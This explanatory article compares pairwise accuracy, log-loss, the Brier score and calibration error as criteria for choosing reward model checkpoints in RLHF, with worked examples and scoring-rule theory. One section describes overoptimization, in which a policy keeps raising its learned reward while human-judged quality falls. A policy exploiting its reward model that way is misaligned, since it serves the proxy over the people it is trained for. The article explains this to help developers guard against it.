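# Choosing reward model checkpoints: pairwise accuracy compared with log-loss, the Brier score and calibration

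## What is a reward model checkpoint, and why must one be chosen?

A reward model gives a single number, the reward, to a response to a prompt. Developers train it to give higher numbers to the responses people prefer. It is used mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models on people's judgements. Developers collect comparisons between responses, fit a reward model to them, and then train a language model, called the policy, to write responses that get a high reward. Training a reward model takes thousands of small steps, and the software saves copies of the model, known as checkpoints, at intervals. The checkpoints differ, and only one will be used to train the policy, so developers have to choose one.

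Developers usually report a reward model's quality as pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the preferred response gets the higher reward. But a reward model is meant to train a good policy, and accuracy may or may not predict how good that policy will be. The main alternatives are log-loss, the Brier score and calibration error, which also take into account how confident the reward model's predictions are.

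### From a comparison to a reward

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. For each comparison, a labeler read two summaries and wrote down what each seemed to mean, then saw the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how sure they were. This produced a preference pair, which is two responses to one prompt with a label for the preferred one. Most pairs got a single label. Labelers agreed with each other on only 72% of comparisons, so a second labeler would often have reversed the first one's choice.

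Since the labels are noisy, a reward model has to predict the probability of a preference. The standard assumption for this is the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives in a few lines. Each response has a positive strength p, and a judge prefers A to B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward, p = exp(r), and dividing through by exp(r(A)) gives

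P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the margin. A margin of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, a margin of 1 to 73% and a margin of 2 to 88%.

To get rewards out of a language model, Stiennon and colleagues took one that already wrote summaries and added a layer that outputs a single number. They then trained the whole network to minimize, on average over the pairs,

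loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)),

where x is the prompt. If the reward model gives the preferred summary 1.4 and the other 0.4, the loss on that pair is 0.31. Had the labeler chosen the other summary, the same two rewards would have cost 1.31. The same average over pairs that the developers kept out of training is the held-out log-loss.

This loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 5 to both summaries' rewards leaves the margin, the probability and the loss unchanged. The added constant can also vary from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. For any function c(x), the rewards r(x, y) and r(x, y) + c(x) therefore fit the comparisons equally well. We can learn from the comparisons how much better one response is than another to the same prompt, but not whether a response to one prompt is better than a response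 to a different prompt.

Developers set the overall level of the rewards by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the rewards so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the same adjustment, using labelers' demonstrations, for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Subtracting a mean fixes one constant for the whole data set but does not fix the level for each prompt. Developers cannot rescale the margins as freely, because doubling every reward would turn a 73% prediction into an 88% one and change the loss.

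### From a reward to a policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which doesn't change the policy's weights. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Only the order of the rewards affects which response is kept. The reward model has no influence when n = 1, but when n is in the thousands it selects responses that the policy rarely writes, and it may have been trained on few examples like them.

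Policy-gradient training changes the policy's weights. Both OpenAI teams used proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes a response, the reward model scores the complete response, and an update makes the tokens of better-than-expected responses more likely and those of worse-than-expected responses less likely. Another network, the value function, supplies the expectation by predicting the reward still to come at each token. PPO also limits how far one update can move the probabilities. Stiennon and colleagues ran PPO for a million episodes and initialized the value function from the reward model, so their choice of reward model affected the policy through both the scores and the value function's starting weights.

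Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Hugging Face's *Paper Index* traces to the paper *DeepSeekMath*, does without a value function. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage, the number that decides how strongly the update favours or discourages it, is

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

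For rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 3, the advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Rewards of 10, 20, 20 and 30 give the same advantages. Subtracting the mean removes any constant c(x) the reward model adds for the prompt, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale.

In both kinds of training developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the policy as it stood before optimization. Stiennon and colleagues trained on

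R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where π is the current policy, π_ref the reference policy, and β a coefficient that they set to 0.05. The InstructGPT team used 0.02. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, hence the name KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for it: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps the responses close to the kind that the reward model saw in training. The penalty also gives the scale of the rewards a practical meaning under PPO. Doubling every reward has the same effect on this objective as halving β, so two checkpoints that rank all responses identically can still produce different policies.

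### When more optimization makes the policy worse

A reward model approximates human judgement best near its training data, and optimization moves the policy away from that data. Stiennon and colleagues measured the effect by training a range of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and asking labelers to compare the policies' summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With stronger optimization, the labelers' preference fell increasingly short of what the reward model predicted, until the model's scores were anti-correlated with human judgement. This pattern, in which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls, is called overoptimization.

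The same thing happens with cruder targets. When Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n sampling to optimize ROUGE, a score based on word overlap with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with their reward models. The target therefore affects how soon quality peaks and how high, so the choice of reward model matters in practice.

Overoptimization differs from overfitting in a way that matters for choosing a checkpoint. Lambert's *Over Optimization* explains that an overfitted model gets better on its training examples but worse on held-out examples of the same task. In overoptimization, the policy does get better at earning the reward, but the reward only approximates the true goal. Held-out preference pairs are good for detecting overfitting in a reward model. However, they come from policies that existed when labelers compared the responses, so they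 can miss errors in responses that only a heavily optimized policy would write. Lambert adds that PPO typically moves the policy much further from the reference, in KL terms, than best-of-n sampling does. A reward model that works well for picking the best of a few samples may therefore fail in a full PPO run.

### The selection problem

Suppose a developer has K candidate reward models, one held-out set of preference pairs, and a fixed recipe for optimization: a starting policy, a set of prompts, an algorithm, a value of β and a number of steps. The candidates may be checkpoints from one training run, or the final models from several runs with different random seeds and learning rates. Applying the recipe to candidate k would yield a policy π(k) with some true quality J(π(k)), for instance the share of its responses that people prefer to those of a fixed baseline. The developer wants the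 candidate with the highest J, but in practice can compute only a score S(k) on the held-out pairs. The developer therefore needs a score S that can be used to pick a candidate whose J is as close as possible to the highest among the K.

Measuring J directly for every candidate would take too much compute and paid labeling. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning to train their 6.7-billion-parameter summarization policy. Training a policy for each of ten candidates would have taken about 3,200 GPU-days, and they would also have had to pay labelers to judge the ten policies. Scoring a candidate on held-out pairs only requires running it once over each response.

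Other areas of machine learning also involve choosing a checkpoint. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats the choice as a decision under limited information, in which a rule must pick one checkpoint using a small validation set and an independent test set then shows how good the pick was. In supervised fine-tuning, where a language model learns to imitate example responses, the checkpoint is the finished product, so a test can measure its quality directly. A reward model checkpoint is used to train another model, so the test that matters can be run only after that compute-intensive training.

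The size of the held-out set also limits how precisely any score can distinguish the candidates. If a reward model is about 70% accurate, measuring its accuracy on 1,000 pairs gives a standard error of roughly 1.4 percentage points. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the training data raised validation accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8%. Scoring two candidates on the same pairs cancels some of the sampling noise, but neighbouring checkpoints from one run are likely to differ by less than the gain from doubling the data.

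### What developers have selected on

Stiennon and colleagues chose among separate runs. They tried at least seven learning rates and between three and ten random seeds, trained each reward model for one epoch (a single pass through the data), and kept the one that "performs best on the development portion of the validation set". They do not name the metric there, but elsewhere they report their reward models' quality as validation accuracy. For this choice, they used only validation pairs with confident labels, setting each labeler's confidence threshold so that the labels above it should agree with the researchers' own 80% of the time on average. This filter makes the labels more reliable, but it also discards many close calls, for which a well-calibrated reward model should predict a probability near 50%. Losing those pairs weakens any test of whether the model's moderate probabilities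 are right.

The InstructGPT team chose its checkpoint mostly by setting the length of training. It trained one 6-billion-parameter reward model for a single epoch and used it for policies of every size. Changing the learning rate by up to half made little difference, but training for several epochs quickly led to overfitting and clearly worsened validation loss. The case for stopping after one epoch thus rests on held-out log-loss. The team also considered 175-billion-parameter reward models, which could reach a lower validation loss but were less stable in training and needed far more compute to use. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter models led to equally strong PPO policies. This is slight evidence that a better held-out score does not necessarily lead to a better policy, although the models differed in size and the team gives few details.

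In the same paper, validation loss for the supervised fine-tuned models began to worsen after one epoch, yet further training, up to 16 epochs, improved both their reward model scores and their ratings from people. The team therefore selected these models by reward model score, which it had found to predict human preferences better than validation loss did. These models generate text, and their loss measures how well they predict each token of a demonstration, so the result may not carry over to reward models. But because the team used the chosen reward model to select the fine-tuned models too, any fault in it could affect more than the PPO runs.

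Training for one epoch is still the most common practice, according to Lambert's textbook, but the defaults of current open-source libraries vary. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, this widely used RLHF library trains reward models for three epochs by default and saves a checkpoint every 500 steps. It does not evaluate on held-out data during training or automatically return to the best checkpoint, so a developer who keeps the defaults ends up with the last version of the model. If the developer turns on the return to the best checkpoint, the library chooses it by loss, which Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists as the default metric for the underlying training code. Selecting by accuracy requires another setting.

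NVIDIA's library NeMo RL lets users choose the metric for selecting checkpoints, and its guide, *Reward Model Training in NeMo RL*, uses validation loss as the example. Ai2's *Reward Modeling (RM)*, the guide to the code behind the Tülu 3 reward model, lists held-out accuracy, loss and average margin among the logged metrics but gives no rule for choosing between checkpoints. Neither Hugging Face nor Ai2 lists the Brier score or calibration error among its metrics for reward model training. The only criterion these libraries suggest for keeping a checkpoint is log-loss, though accuracy may be the figure that developers quote.

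### Checkpoints of one run and unrelated reward models

Choosing among checkpoints of one run is a narrower task than ranking reward models from different developers. Checkpoints of one run share a starting point, a data set and a data order, and they are likely to share many errors. For example, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model of Stiennon and colleagues was biased towards longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model gave the improved version the higher reward 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time. If the bias comes from the training data, every late checkpoint will probably have it, and no selection rule can remove it. Late checkpoints more often differ in how large their margins are and how much they have memorized.

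Unrelated reward models differ in size, base model and training data, and their accuracies can differ widely. A stronger base model may raise both the accuracy of the reward model and the quality of the policy trained against it. Across a large collection of models, this could produce a high correlation between the two even if accuracy were useless for telling apart two checkpoints 500 steps from each other. Runs that differ only in their random seed are an intermediate case. They share data and architecture, but Stiennon and colleagues found that the order of the data and the initial weights of the output layer were enough to affect the result. Most experiments that compare held-out scores with optimized policies use unrelated reward models, so applying their findings to the checkpoints of a single run is an extrapolation.

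## What do accuracy, log-loss, the Brier score and calibration error measure?

To compare two checkpoints, a developer runs both on the same held-out preference pairs and gets a margin for each pair. Accuracy, log-loss, the Brier score and calibration error all summarize those margins, but they can rank the two checkpoints differently.

### Definitions for preference pairs

Let m be the margin in favour of the response the labeler preferred, and p = σ(m) the probability that the reward model gives to that choice. Over the held-out pairs,

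accuracy = share of pairs with m > 0,

log-loss = average of −ln p,

Brier score = average of (1 − p)².

Higher accuracy is better, while lower log-loss and Brier scores are better. A single pair contributes the following amounts:

| Margin m | Probability p | Ranking | Log-loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.993 | right | 0.007 | 0.00004 |
| 2 | 0.881 | right | 0.127 | 0.014 |
| −2 | 0.119 | wrong | 2.127 | 0.776 |
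| −5 | 0.007 | wrong | 5.007 | 0.987 |
| −10 | 0.00005 | wrong | 10.000 | 1.000 |

When the reward model ranks a pair wrongly, the log-loss grows roughly linearly with the margin and has no upper limit, while the Brier score for one pair never exceeds 1. Accuracy counts all wrong rankings equally, whatever the margin.

Calibration is a property of a set of predictions. A reward model is calibrated if the responses it gives a 70% chance of being preferred are preferred 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), the developer sorts the predictions into bins by probability, takes the gap between the average predicted probability and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

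Preference data sets usually list the preferred response first, which distorts ECE if the developer scores only the probability of the first response. Every outcome is then a 1, so even a perfectly calibrated model shows a gap of 30 points in its 70% bin. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for adding uncertainty estimates to reward models, therefore enters each pair in both orders, with opposite labels. Counting how often the response the model scores higher is the preferred one gives the same result, as long as no bin straddles 50%.

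### Which scores reward the true probability?

Suppose a share η of labelers would prefer response 1 to response 2, and the reward model predicts a probability q that a labeler prefers response 1. A held-out label is the preference of one labeler drawn at random. A loss is a proper scoring rule if q = η minimizes its expected value, and strictly proper if no other q does. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) check whether a loss is proper by differentiating its expected value with respect to q in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*.

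The expected log-loss is −η ln q − (1 − η) ln(1 − q), and its slope with respect to q is (q − η) / (q(1 − q)).

For the Brier score, the expected loss is η(1 − q)² + (1 − η)q², and its slope is 2(q − η).

Both slopes are negative when q is below η and positive when q is above it. Each expected loss therefore has a single minimum, at q = η, so both scores are strictly proper. If η is 0.7, the expected log-loss is 0.611 for a prediction of 0.7, 0.765 for 0.9 and 1.389 for 0.99. The corresponding expected Brier scores are 0.210, 0.250 and 0.294.

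Accuracy is only weakly proper. Predicting the true probability η minimizes the expected error rate, but so does any other prediction on the same side of 0.5. When η is 0.7, for example, predictions of 0.51 and 0.99 both have an expected error rate of 30%. Accuracy therefore measures whether the reward model favors the response most labelers prefer, but not how well it predicts the size of that majority.

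Some natural-looking scores are not proper. One is the average probability that the reward model gives to the labeler's choice. When η is above one half, the expected value of this score, ηq + (1 − η)(1 − q), keeps rising until q reaches 1. Buja and colleagues use the equivalent loss, the absolute difference between prediction and outcome, as an example of a loss that is not proper. The average margin, which Ai2's training code logs next to accuracy and loss, is also improper. If the model's margin in favour of response 1 is d, the expected margin in favour of the labeler's choice is (2η − 1)d, so inflating every correct margin improves the score without limit. Selecting on either score would tend to favour overconfident checkpoints.

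### Why a low calibration error can mean little

ECE is not a proper score either, because a model that ignores its input can reach zero. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, gives the example of a classifier that always predicts the overall frequency of each class. The equivalent reward model gives every response the same reward, so all its predictions are 0.5. Since each pair enters the calculation in both orders, exactly half the outcomes are 1, and the ECE is zero on any held-out set.

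With unlimited data, a model that predicted the true probabilities would also have an ECE of zero, but on a finite sample its ECE can be higher than the uninformative model's. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Always predicting 0.5 leaves only sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. Predicting the true probabilities gives an ECE of at least 1/3, because every prediction is different and is compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1. Wider bins reduce this effect. But they prove that for earlier calibration measures, including binned ECE, replacing all the predictions with their average never increases the error, whatever the outcomes.

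They then construct a measure without this flaw. It splits the predictions into two bins at a random boundary and squares the total error in each bin. Only the true probabilities minimize its expected value. It still measures calibration, so the constant prediction's error also approaches zero as the sample grows.

ECE can also jump when the predictions barely change. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) shows this with two predictions that start at one half and move slightly apart. A reward model that gives all responses equal rewards predicts 0.5 for every pair and has an ECE of 0. If labelers are unanimous on every pair and the model learns to rank every pair correctly, but with a margin of only 0.04, it predicts 0.51 for responses that always win, and its ECE rises to 0.49. Meanwhile, its accuracy rises from chance to 100%, and its log-loss falls slightly, from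 0.693 to 0.673. An early checkpoint with small margins could therefore have a higher ECE than an untrained one.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that binned estimates of calibration error are biased and do not reliably converge to the true value. ECE is more useful as a filter than as the quantity to minimize. When choosing training settings, *RewardUQ* discards those with an ECE above 0.05, applies a similar limit to the calibration of the models' uncertainty bounds, and ranks the rest by a score that rewards confident correct rankings and penalizes confident wrong ones.

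### What log-loss and the Brier score weigh most heavily

Log-loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper, so propriety is no reason to choose one over the other. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that strictly proper scores often rank forecasts differently and that there is no obvious reason to prefer a particular one. Schervish's 1989 theorem explains these differences by breaking every proper score down into simple decisions.

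Suppose someone must decide whether to act as if response 1 were better, and acts only if the predicted probability q is above a threshold c. Acting when labelers prefer response 2 incurs a loss of c, and failing to act when they prefer response 1 incurs a loss of 1 − c. With these losses, c is the right threshold, because for someone who knew the true probability η, acting would have the lower expected loss exactly when η is above c. At c = 0.9, for example, the loss from a wrong action is nine times the loss from a missed one, so acting is better only when the probability is above 90%.

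Write L(c) for the cost of this decision on one pair. The theorem states that every proper score is, up to terms that do not depend on q and some technical conditions, a weighted sum of these costs over all thresholds:

loss = ∫ L(c) w(c) dc, with c running from 0 to 1.

The weight w(c) is never negative, and the score is strictly proper if the weight is positive almost everywhere. Buja and colleagues work out the weights for the common scores. Log-loss has the weight 1 / (c(1 − c)). The Brier score has a constant weight, which is 2 for the version defined above. The error rate, which is 1 minus accuracy, has all its weight at c = 1/2, so accuracy tests only the decision made at that threshold.

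These weights are easy to check for a pair in which the labeler prefers response 1. The decision-maker then errs at every threshold c from q up to 1, losing 1 − c each time. With the log-loss weight, the integral of (1 − c) / (c(1 − c)) from q to 1 is the integral of 1/c, which is −ln q. With the Brier weight, the integral of 2(1 − c) from q to 1 is (1 − q)². *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a study of how to combine forecasts, confirmed the relation numerically for log-loss. In its simulations, the direct calculation and the sum over thresholds agreed to four decimal places.

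The log-loss weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5, 11 at 0.9 and 101 at 0.99, so log-loss emphasizes extreme probabilities much more than the Brier score does. Probability thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99 correspond to margins of 2.2 and 4.6. When thresholds are expressed as margins, log-loss weights them all equally, however large. The Brier score puts 90% of its weight on margins between about −3 and 3. It therefore mostly measures whether the reward model gets the direction and rough strength of moderate preferences right, while log-loss also measures whether a margin of 8 should have been 5.

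### Does a low log-loss guarantee a good ranking?

Developers train on log-loss even when they care about ranking, because accuracy changes in jumps and its gradient is zero everywhere else, so gradient descent can't optimize it. They use log-loss as a surrogate for the error rate. In *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) worked out how much a low surrogate loss implies about the error rate.

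Their result concerns excess losses. The excess log-loss is the amount by which a reward model's expected log-loss exceeds that of the true probabilities. The excess ranking error is the amount by which its error rate exceeds that of a model that always sides with the majority of labelers. Applied to log-loss, their theorem gives

ψ(excess ranking error) ≤ excess log-loss,

where ψ(θ) = ½[(1 + θ) ln(1 + θ) + (1 − θ) ln(1 − θ)].

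Since ψ(θ) is at least θ²/2, the excess ranking error is at most √(2 × excess log-loss).

The argument starts with a single pair for which 70% of labelers prefer response 1. Ranking the pair the wrong way raises the expected error from 0.3 to 0.7, an excess of 0.4. A model that ranks it the wrong way must predict 0.5 or less for response 1. Within that range, a prediction of 0.5 has the lowest expected log-loss, 0.693, compared with 0.611 for predicting the true 0.7. The excess log-loss is therefore at least 0.082, which is ψ(0.4). Because ψ is convex, Jensen's inequality extends the relation from single pairs to averages over many pairs.

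The guarantee is loose, since even a small excess log-loss of 0.005 allows an excess ranking error of up to 10 percentage points. Bartlett and colleagues also show that the guarantee tightens when few cases are close to an even split. If labelers never split more evenly than 70 to 30, the reasoning above limits the excess ranking error to about 4.9 times the excess log-loss, or 2.4 points in this example. Human preference data contain many close calls, so the weaker guarantee is probably the relevant one.

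But a low excess ranking error does not guarantee a low log-loss. Suppose 70% of labelers prefer response 1 in every pair, and a checkpoint always gives response 1 a probability of 0.999. It ranks the pairs as well as any model could, so its excess ranking error is zero. Its log-loss is 2.07, while the lowest possible is 0.611. Scaling up its margins further would raise the log-loss without limit and leave the ranking unchanged.

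The theorem also compares a checkpoint with the true probabilities, which nobody knows, not with another checkpoint. A checkpoint with a log-loss of 0.60 can rank fewer pairs correctly than one with a log-loss of 0.62. Accuracy is guaranteed to approach its highest possible value only as log-loss approaches its lowest.

### Three checkpoints compared

Three hypothetical checkpoints are scored on the same ten pairs. Checkpoint A always gives the response with the higher reward a 0.7 probability of being preferred, and it ranks seven pairs correctly. Checkpoint B always gives that response a probability of 0.99 and ranks eight pairs correctly. Checkpoint C gives every response the same reward, so it always predicts 0.5. Ten pairs are far too few for a real comparison, but the scores would be the same on 10,000 pairs with these proportions.

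| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Log-loss | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.611 | 0.210 | 0 |
| B | 80% | 0.929 | 0.196 | 0.19 |
| C | 50% | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0 |

C's accuracy is 50% if a tie counts as half correct, and 0% under the definition in *RewardUQ*, which counts a tie as an error.

B scores better than A on accuracy and the Brier score, but worse on log-loss. Each of B's two mistakes adds 4.605 to its total log-loss, and together they account for almost all of it. This puts B behind even C, whose predictions contain no information about the responses. In the Brier score, each mistake can add at most 1 to the total, and B's eight correct predictions add almost nothing, so B finishes slightly ahead of A. A and C have the same ECE, although A ranks 70% of the pairs correctly and C doesn't rank any of them.

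The threshold representation shows why the two proper scores disagree. Suppose someone acts on a checkpoint's favourite only when its probability exceeds c. B leads to smaller losses at every threshold up to about 0.78, because it is right more often. Above that, A leads to smaller losses, because its probability of 0.7 no longer triggers an action, while B still triggers actions that are wrong 20% of the time. B has the better Brier score because that score weights all thresholds equally, but A has the better log-loss because log-loss gives extra weight to high thresholds.

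B is the better checkpoint if the only task is to choose between two responses like these. But in PPO training with the same KL coefficient, B's margins of 4.6 would push the policy much harder than A's margins of 0.85, including on the pairs that B ranks wrongly. Part of B's poor log-loss comes from the scale of its margins, which a developer can correct after training without changing how B ranks responses.

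### Noisy labels and disagreement

Most held-out pairs have a single noisy label, which limits how good any score can be. If the reward model predicts with probability q that the first response is preferred, and a labeler prefers it with probability η, the expected Brier score on the pair is (q − η)² + η(1 − η). The first term depends on the reward model. The second comes from disagreement among labelers and is the same for every checkpoint. It therefore doesn't bias comparisons between checkpoints, but it makes the absolute score hard to interpret.

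The agreement rate between labelers gives a rough estimate of the best scores a reward model can reach. If a fraction η of people prefer the first response in a pair, two people drawn independently disagree with probability 2η(1 − η), so the lowest possible Brier score is half the disagreement rate. Labelers in OpenAI's summarization work agreed 72% of the time, which would put the lowest Brier score at 0.14. The highest possible accuracy depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. It is 72% if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 83% if they split 83 to 17 on every pair. An accuracy in the low seventies might therefore be close to the maximum or well below it. The lowest possible log-loss also depends on the spread and is between 0.39 and 0.45.

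Outright labeling mistakes affect the scores differently. Suppose 20% of labels are reversed at random. A true difference of 5 points in accuracy between two checkpoints shrinks to 3 points, so the better one still leads on average, but detecting its lead takes more pairs. For log-loss, the Brier score and ECE, the reversed labels change which predicted probabilities score best. Where 95% of careful labelers would prefer a response, only 77% of the recorded labels do, so a model that predicts 95% looks overconfident. A single reversed label can also affect log-loss more than the other scores. On a set of 1,000 pairs, one wrong label on a pair with a margin of 10 adds 0.01 to the log-loss, but changes accuracy and the Brier score by only 0.001.

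How large the margins should be depends on the labelers' skill. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) models this skill as a multiplier on the true difference in reward. Labels are random when the multiplier is zero and approach perfection as it grows. For a true difference of 1, 88% of labels favour the better response if the multiplier is 2, and 62% do if it is 0.5. A reward model that is calibrated for one group of labelers may therefore be miscalibrated for another, even if both groups on average rank every pair the same way. The best ranking would be the same for both groups, so accuracy would favour the same choice with enough data.

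Some data sets have several labels per pair but keep only the majority's choice, which *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes as standard practice. This hides the disagreement that a proper score needs to penalize overconfidence. Suppose 60% of people prefer response 1 and a reward model gives it a probability of 0.9. On individual labels, its expected log-loss is 0.98, worse than the 0.67 for predicting 0.6. If the data set records only that the majority preferred response 1, the log-loss is 0.11 for predicting 0.9 and 0.51 for predicting 0.6. The score is still proper, but it now rewards predicting the majority's choice instead of the share of people who prefer each response.

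The same paper found that this kind of overconfidence is common. Reward models gave similar margins to pairs on which annotators disagreed and pairs on which they largely agreed, even when trained on every annotator's label. Accuracy cannot detect this, and log-loss on majority labels would not penalize it. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead trains on the fraction of annotators who preferred each response, with a proper loss, and uses a Brier score that compares the predicted probabilities with those fractions. With enough labels per pair, the best possible score is close to zero, so the score's absolute level becomes meaningful.

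### Ties

Sometimes people see no difference between two responses. If the labeling form requires a choice, the label is then close to a coin flip. Every checkpoint gets about half of these pairs right, so including them moves all accuracies towards 50% and adds noise. Log-loss and the Brier score can still distinguish checkpoints on these pairs, because both are lowest on average when the margin is near zero. If the form allows ties, the developer can code a tie as an outcome of one half, and both scores are still lowest at a prediction of 0.5. Accuracy has no natural way to count ties, and many data sets leave them out.

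Forced choices also distort training. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that if labelers perceive ties but cannot report them, the reward model will misstate the strength of preferences. Held-out pairs collected with the same form also record no ties, so a good log-loss or a low ECE on them would not reveal the error.

*Ties Matter* (2023) includes ties when measuring the accuracy of automatic metrics for machine translation. It gives a metric credit both for ranking a pair of translations correctly and for predicting a tie where people saw one. Older statistics that count every predicted tie as an error are biased against metrics that predict many ties. Few metrics give exactly equal scores, so the paper treats any difference below a fitted threshold as a tie. Reward models would need such a threshold too, because they rarely give two responses exactly the same reward.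 Benchmark evaluations can also leave ties out. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026), which tests the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, excludes the benchmark's ties category because those prompts have several correct answers and the test assumes only one.

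## Why do accuracy and log-loss favour different checkpoints of one training run?

As training continues, a reward model can get better at ranking responses while its probabilities become too extreme, so accuracy improves but log-loss can get worse. Selecting on log-loss may therefore give an earlier checkpoint than selecting on accuracy. Log-loss can be split into two parts to measure how much of it comes from weak discrimination between responses and how much from the wrong level of confidence.

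### Calibration error and refinement error

Take all the held-out pairs for which a checkpoint predicts the same probability q that response 1 is the preferred one, and let f be the share of those pairs in which it is. The average Brier score in this group splits as it did for a single pair, with f in place of η:

Brier score = (q − f)² + f(1 − f).

The average log-loss splits in the same way:

−f ln q − (1 − f) ln(1 − q) = KL(f, q) + H(f),

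where KL(f, q) = f ln(f/q) + (1 − f) ln((1 − f)/(1 − q)) is the KL divergence between the observed and predicted probabilities, and H(f) = −f ln f − (1 − f) ln(1 − f) is the entropy of the outcomes.

In both equations, the first term on the right is zero when q equals f. Its average over all groups is the calibration error. The other term depends only on the outcomes within the group, and its average is the refinement error. Every proper score splits this way, a result Berta and colleagues take from a 2009 paper by Jochen Bröcker. The calibration error in this split is a different quantity from the ECE.

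Refinement error is low when the predictions sort the pairs into groups where one outcome is much more common than the other. Disagreement among labelers sets a minimum for this error. The rest, called the grouping loss, arises when the model gives the same margin to pairs that labelers split differently, such as 90 to 10 and 60 to 40. The grouping loss is the only part of the refinement error that varies between checkpoints.

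Of the three hypothetical checkpoints from the previous section, A predicts 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, B predicts 0.99 and is right 80% of the time, and C always predicts 0.5.

| Checkpoint | Log-loss | Calibration error | Refinement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.611 | 0 | 0.611 |
| B | 0.929 | 0.429 | 0.500 |
| C | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

Checkpoint B has the worst log-loss but the lowest refinement error. Almost half of its log-loss comes from predicting 99% where 80% would have been right.

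### Why margins keep growing

The training loss on a pair, −ln σ(m), falls as the margin m grows and never reaches zero. Raising the margin of a correctly ranked pair from 5 to 10 lowers its loss from 0.007 to 0.00005. If the reward model ranks every training pair correctly, which a large network can do by memorizing them, multiplying all its rewards by any constant above 1 reduces the training loss, so further training keeps increasing the margins.

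Most pairs have only one label. If each pair had many, disagreement among labelers would limit the margins. In the first epoch, every pair is new to the model, so it can lower its loss only by learning patterns that carry over from other pairs. From the second epoch on, it can also do so by memorizing labels. If 60% of people prefer response 1 and the one recorded label agrees with them, the best prediction for new labels is 0.6, but repeated training on that label pushes the prediction towards 1.

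The effect on held-out pairs is easy to calculate if all margins have the same size m and a share a of the pairs are ranked correctly. Correct pairs lose ln(1 + e^(−m)) each and incorrect pairs lose m more, so

log-loss = ln(1 + e^(−m)) + (1 − a)m.

At 70% accuracy, the lowest possible log-loss is 0.611, at a margin of 0.85. Suppose further training raises accuracy to 72% and the margins to 2. The log-loss rises to 0.687, although the model now ranks more pairs correctly. Accuracy would have to reach 76% to bring the log-loss back to 0.611 with margins of 2.

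Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) reported this pattern in image classifiers in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and cut the learning rate at epoch 250. Test error and test log-loss both dropped immediately. Log-loss then rose for the rest of training, while test error fell from 29% to 27%. Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the training loss further only by becoming more confident. They also found that deeper and wider networks could have lower classification error but higher ECE.

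Preference data may not follow this pattern as closely, because people often disagree about which response is better, whereas they agree on what most photographs show. Memorizing noisy labels can worsen a reward model's ranking of responses as well as its confidence, and then accuracy and log-loss get worse together.

### Dividing the margins by one constant

If the only problem is that all the margins are too large, a developer can correct it after training with temperature scaling. This divides every reward, and therefore every margin, by a single positive number T, the temperature, chosen to minimize log-loss on held-out data. The ranking and the accuracy don't change.

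For checkpoint B, the best temperature is about 3.3. It shrinks B's margins from 4.6 to 1.39 and lowers its predicted probabilities from 0.99 to 0.80, which matches its accuracy. B's log-loss drops from 0.929 to 0.500 and its Brier score from 0.196 to 0.160. The best temperature for A is 1, so its scores stay at 0.611 and 0.210. B now has better accuracy, log-loss and Brier score than A, and both checkpoints have an ECE of zero. The correction changes the scale of B's margins, and whether that scale matters to the policy depends on how the developer optimizes the policy.

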